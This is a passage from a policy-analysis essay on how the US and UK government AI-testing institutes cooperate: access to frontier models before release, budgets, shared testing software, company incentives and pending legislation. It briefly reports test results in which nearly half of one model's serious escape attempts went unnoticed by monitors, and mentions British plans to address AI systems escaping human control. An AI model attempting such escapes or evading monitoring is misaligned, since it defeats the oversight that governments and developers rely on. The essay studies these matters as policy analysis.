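These are the prizes from Schelling's game of heads and tails. A fixed order with the United States first would be stable, because Britain would rather have 2 than nothing and the United States would have no reason to change it. Stein would call this a coordination problem, even though the gains are unequal. No British official is known to have asked to go first, which makes a fixed order look quite attainable.

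But the White House has an additional option, which is to keep the British out altogether. Say that 1 of the 3 units the United States gets by going first comes from what the British later find and pass on. If it shuts them out, it loses that 1 and gains whatever exclusive knowledge is worth. If exclusivity is worth 0.5, the total is 2.5, and the United States does better to keep the line moving. At 1.5, the total is 3.5 and it does better to close the door. Britain gets 0 either way and can't respond in kind, because the companies aren't British. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.)

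A fixed order would therefore be self-enforcing only if British findings were worth more to the US government than exclusivity. The December results suggest they are worth something, because a government that plans to use AI agents in its own networks would want to know that nearly half of one model's serious escape attempts went unnoticed. The British findings added less if American officials had similar results of their own, but whether they did is secret.

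The September request was probably not a defection in Stein's sense, because there doesn't seem to have been an agreement to cheat on. Neither the 2024 memorandum nor the 2025 technology deal is known to have promised Britain early access to American models. Also, only one side was tempted, unlike in the example of governments hiding what they learn from each other, where both are.

The dispute looks much more like bargaining in Fearon's sense, over the terms of British testing, with the American side in the stronger position. Stein's rule that the Cadillac crosses the intersection before the Volkswagen is a fair comparison, as long as the Volkswagen eventually crosses too.

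That depends on timing, which a phrase like "America first" leaves out. Suppose a developer has a model ready 40 days before its planned release, and American testers use all 30 days the June order allows. British testers then have ten days. If the model is ready only 30 days ahead, they have none, and a rule about the order of testing keeps them from testing before release, even though nobody decided to exclude them. A workable agreement would need a maximum length for the American turn and a minimum for the British one.

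Such an agreement would be fairly easy to monitor, because the UK institute knows when it receives a model and when the developer releases it. But it can't know everything that American testers learned in the meantime, or whether they passed on their most serious findings. So the timing of access can probably be settled by bargaining, while the sharing of findings could still turn into the collaboration problem that Stein describes. Because the September dispute was about timing, it provides almost no evidence on whether either government was hiding its findings.

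### Repair or permission?

An optimist could read the episode as showing that cooperation can recover on its own. The White House departed from an established practice, found that doing so had drawbacks, and returned to it within weeks. Anthropic then gave the British deeper access to Mythos 5.2 than courtesy alone would have required. On this reading, access was more self-enforcing than it seemed, because even the stronger side was worse off after abandoning it.

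That reading depends on the American side having lost something, and nobody has identified a loss. American testers kept their access throughout. They may have missed a few British results over the six weeks, but no American official is known to have complained.

The only available account of why British testers regained access, which Butcher takes from the *Telegraph*, is that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. Lobbying fits either explanation, since Narayan may have convinced the Americans that they needed British testers or may have asked an ally for a favor. Either way, the testers regained access because the White House changed its mind, and Britain could not have restored it alone.

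The request may also have ended as planned, if officials only wanted a hold until American testers had finished with particular models and that testing was done by October. But the *Telegraph* described a reversal, which doesn't fit a planned ending well. Reuters connected the change to a softer American attitude toward AI safety generally, noting that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. If Reuters is right, Britain benefited from a change in American politics that had little to do with Britain.

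There is little sign that Britain made a concession on AI policy in exchange for the reversal, though the partial revival of the suspended technology deal later that month might raise suspicions of one. Narayan was due to give a speech the day after the *Telegraph* report, arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, which was close to the opposite of Trump's position. If the British government had just made promises to regain access, it would probably have scheduled the speech for another week.

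On balance, the evidence suggests that British access depends on permission, rather than that the arrangement was repaired. The British regained access and used it well, but no published rule stops the White House from making the same request before the next launch. Permission can still last a long time if the government that gives it keeps finding it useful. The payoff model predicted disputes over access unless the terms were clear and each side could check them. The terms were unclear and a dispute followed, as predicted, though this was not a very demanding test of the model.

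Several missing facts could change this assessment:

- The date and wording of the request would show whether it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, and whether the White House wanted a delay or a ban.
- The text of the testing framework would show whether allied governments have a place in it. If they do, the September request may have been a clumsy application of a fixed order.
- The terms of the reversal are unknown, including whether anyone wrote them down. American testers may still go first, with the British now sure of a turn, or the two may again work at the same time.
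- Internal American discussions before October 11 would be the best evidence on repair. If officials at the NSA or the US center argued that they were losing useful British results, the matching benefit was real and somebody in Washington noticed it.
- The dates of the Mythos 5.2 test would show how long the British had before release. A test lasting three weeks would be a sign of real partnership, and one squeezed into the final two days would not.

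## What kept the two institutes working together?

British testers see American models early only if the US government permits it, but that permission doesn't explain why American testers use British software, or why both institutes put their names to a test of a Chinese model. Each side may gain from matching the other, or may want the tests for its own reasons, or its staff may simply be carrying on as before. Companies may want the testing, or the British may be following the stronger partner. Any explanation has to allow for the US center having spent much of 2026 short of money and without a permanent director.

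### An eighth of the budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News puts that at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which would make the UK budget roughly $80 million. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, the trade association SIIA said the UK institute has ten times the center's staff and funding. Leading Republicans think the American figure is too low. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California said it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

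The center also lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns started in April 2026 and left within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials forced him out over past work at Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, and gave no public reason. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), NIST director Arvind Raman also became the center's acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

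Meanwhile the White House was taking over some of the center's management. In about April, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the center. The October plan would move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more money.

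Cairncross left the government on November 19. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting cyber director, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026). Cairncross's office had asked American companies in September to keep new models from British testers, so the British now have to deal with Davies instead.

### Do common methods save anyone work?

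A shared method could help companies as well as governments. The UK government complained in its founding paper for the institute that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". Two governments that test the same way could supply part of that standard and give a company one list of faults instead of two. The US center's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were a step toward a single list, since they provided for close work with the UK institute on suggested improvements.

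Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, make the most explicit argument about savings. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. If it became the industry standard, they argue, new testing firms would face much lower costs and could hire people who already knew the tools. This is a real benefit of using the same software, but it is a forecast, and most of the savings would go to private testing firms.

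In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave other reasons for the work, praising the institutes for finding flaws that the companies could then fix. A company that wants its flaws found gains more from two teams that attack in different ways, as the institutes did at OpenAI, than from two that do the same thing. The companies' statements therefore support having two testers but offer little support for matching their methods.

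The testers' actions are better evidence. The US center ran its agent tests of DeepSeek with an agent built into Inspect, free software that the UK institute maintains, and the Network's members, including both institutes, wrote guidance on making scores comparable. But a center with $10 million has an obvious reason to use a richer partner's free software, even if it never compares scores with London. Internal messages about why the Americans chose particular settings would help to separate the wish for comparable scores from the wish to save money.

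### Would each government have tested anyway?

Britain would very probably have kept testing AI models without a partner. Its founding paper justified government testing partly by the need for secret knowledge, which doesn't depend on having a partner, and the dangers have grown since. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on September 7 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or slightly more than a fivefold increase each year. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

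The British government also had its own uses for what it learned. By October two pilot projects using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

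The American evidence is at least as strong. Trump's June order gave allies no part in its classified cyber test. If the administration had cared about these tests mainly because the British ran them too, it probably wouldn't have designed one that the British might never see.

Each government's own interests explain why the two run similar tests, but not why they would run one together. In July 2026 they published separate findings on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and each apparently got what it needed. The same month they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which took more coordination. If each were acting only on its own interests, working together would have gained them nothing extra.

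The difference in budgets suggests why the institutes kept working together. The joint assessment used a simulated company network that the UK institute was already running, so the Americans could report results from a test facility they didn't have to build. The British got an American name on the findings, which may make American companies and officials take them more seriously. If that is what happened, each side gained from having something the other lacked. The payoff model doesn't include this kind of gain, since its matching benefit comes from using the same thing as a partner. But neither institute has described the work as a trade, and the American contribution to the Kimi K3 test may have been larger than it looks.

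### Habit and people

The Kimi K3 tests also show how little the work depended on who was in charge. The two institutes tested the model for a joint report in the second half of July, and news that the American institute's director, Fall, had resigned broke on about July 20.

The British leadership had changed too. The UK institute had an interim director in December 2025 and a different director by September 2026. Peter Kyle, who renamed it, no longer spoke for the government on AI, and Britain had a new prime minister. If personal ties kept the partnership going, they were probably between engineers and scientists, whom outsiders rarely hear about. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the UK institute had more than a hundred technical experts, but not how many had been there since 2024. ABC News mentions departures from the US center without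 giving a number.

Staff exchanges would be the most direct evidence for this explanation. The two governments agreed to explore them in 2024 and promised them more firmly in 2025, but it isn't clear whether anyone has moved between the institutes.

Software can preserve a habit even when the people leave. A new tester at the US center who opens the code for its public cyber benchmark finds agents based on Inspect, learns to use them, and builds the next test on top of them. Nobody has to decide again that American and British testers should use the same tools. The habit would look much like a matching benefit until somebody reviewed the arrangement and asked what it was for. Moving the center's senior officials to the White House might prompt such a review, and if the tools were still shared afterward, it would be harder to explain that as habit.

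### Why do companies volunteer?

Testers with security clearances look for flaws at no charge, and the company can fix them before an attacker or a journalist finds them. This gives the company a good reason to give one government access, and a fairly good reason to give two governments access if they look for different things.

Companies have gone further and lobbied for the US center. ABC News reports that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. SIIA, which belongs to the center's research consortium, urged the Senate to pass a bill authorizing the center. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry body to set standards for frontier AI. It would be modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Сизов comments that the center was created for the same mission as the proposed body.

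A stronger center might also help companies avoid state AI laws. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a House proposal that combined a permanent center, responsible for voluntary guidance, with a three-year override of those laws. A company facing different rules in dozens of states could reasonably prefer that package. This is an inference from the bill, and OpenAI may also believe that competent government testing makes its products safer.

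Company interest doesn't fully explain the partnership. It can't account for the Kimi K3 test, which didn't require any American developer to volunteer a model. Nor did it keep Anthropic from launching Mythos 5.1 without British testing in September. Anthropic seems to have valued good relations with Washington more than whatever it gained from British testers.

The companies' appeals for funding also went to the American center, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention that the British one faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in December the White House's new AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. If those auditors find the same flaws as the British center, companies will have less reason to send their models to a foreign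 government.

### Where the companies are

American leverage over developers is the simplest explanation of access to their models. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that these firms are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The US center can't compel a developer to hand over a model either, but its parent department can stop one, as it did with Anthropic in June. No British department has shown that it can do anything similar.

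On October 12, the day after the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed itself, the Cabinet Office announced that the UK institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". British officials were quietly acknowledging that the companies' consent had not been enough, since otherwise they would have had little reason to mention the US government.

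In a speech the same day, Narayan spoke of crossing into "the age of super intelligence". The official transcript spells the term as two words, as does the title of the order that Trump had signed two weeks earlier. The shared spelling is weak evidence that Narayan meant to flatter the White House. Narayan called the technology "artificial intelligence" in the rest of the speech and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which was unlikely to please this White House.

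American leverage is a poor explanation for the institutes' shared testing methods. The United States, the stronger country, adopted British software, and there is no sign that Britain had to change its scoring or tasks to suit the Americans. The United States used its power to influence which models the British could test and when, but there is no public evidence that it also influenced how they tested them.

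### Could a law replace goodwill?

Congress has never formally authorized the US center, as FedScoop notes. Commerce secretaries have been free to reshape it, and one could presumably close it. The main proposals to change this are:

| Proposal | Latest known stage | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Reintroduced in the Senate, February 2026 | Authorize the center to promote voluntary standards; create testing facilities with national laboratories |
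| AI Security and Innovation Act | Passed by a House committee, June 2026 | Make the center permanent, with $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032 |
| Great American AI Act | House draft, June 2026 | Make the center permanent, with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029 |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, December 2026 | Put government evaluators inside AI companies; let the commerce secretary block a release |
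| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, December 2026 | Require approval before release, using independent testers |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill, late 2026 | Rely on independent testers, with power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards |

The first of these, described in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), would leave testing voluntary. The Great American AI Act would too, at least under the center's guidelines. The last three would let the government block a model, and Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would also let the center limit how fast a company's models improve, but most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

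The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress. Its sponsors introduced it on June 18, and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was unanimous. Obernolte, the bill's author, called the $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount.

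The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members of both parties therefore voted for "security", the word that the UK government had chosen 16 months earlier and the Commerce Department had passed over. If the bill became law, both institutes would have "AI Security" in their names. The drafters may not have had Britain in mind, since the new name also keeps the initials CAISI.

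The bill may not get that far. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of the Senate, and lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

Britain has been promising a law for longer. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Before the election, Kyle had said a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should deal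 with most AI systems at the point of use. The government's May 2026 legislative program contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

That autumn, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, the government said it would explore using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents, near misses and the risk that AI systems escape human control. None of those measures would give the institute a right to see a model. In November the Commons committee listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British policy and warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release.

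Parliament could only partly fill that gap. It might make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would probably comply. But Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so such a rule would not have covered the model that British testers most wanted to see. An American law wouldn't help them either, unless Congress also told the center to share access or results with allies.

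### Which explanation fits which layer?

| Layer | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Name | None of the five; domestic politics decided it in each country | London may have been anticipating Washington |
| Scope: biology and cyber | Separate interest | Neither government has had to test for long without the other |
| Test methods | Matching benefit, with habit close behind | Inspect may simply be good free software |
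| Joint exercises | Separate interest, plus the Americans' need for British test facilities | What the Americans contributed is unclear |
| Publication | Separate interest, with each government deciding for itself | American officials haven't explained why the center stopped publishing |
| Access | US leverage, with company interest when Washington doesn't object | The terms on which access returned are unknown |

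Matching benefit is the best explanation in only one row, test methods, and its lead over habit there is small. A larger American budget would test it. If Congress gave the center $100 million a year, the center might use some of it to replace Inspect with its own software. If the British then kept using Inspect, and neither side tried to keep its scores comparable with the other's, the matching-benefit explanation would be wrong, and the Americans would have been using British tools because they were free.
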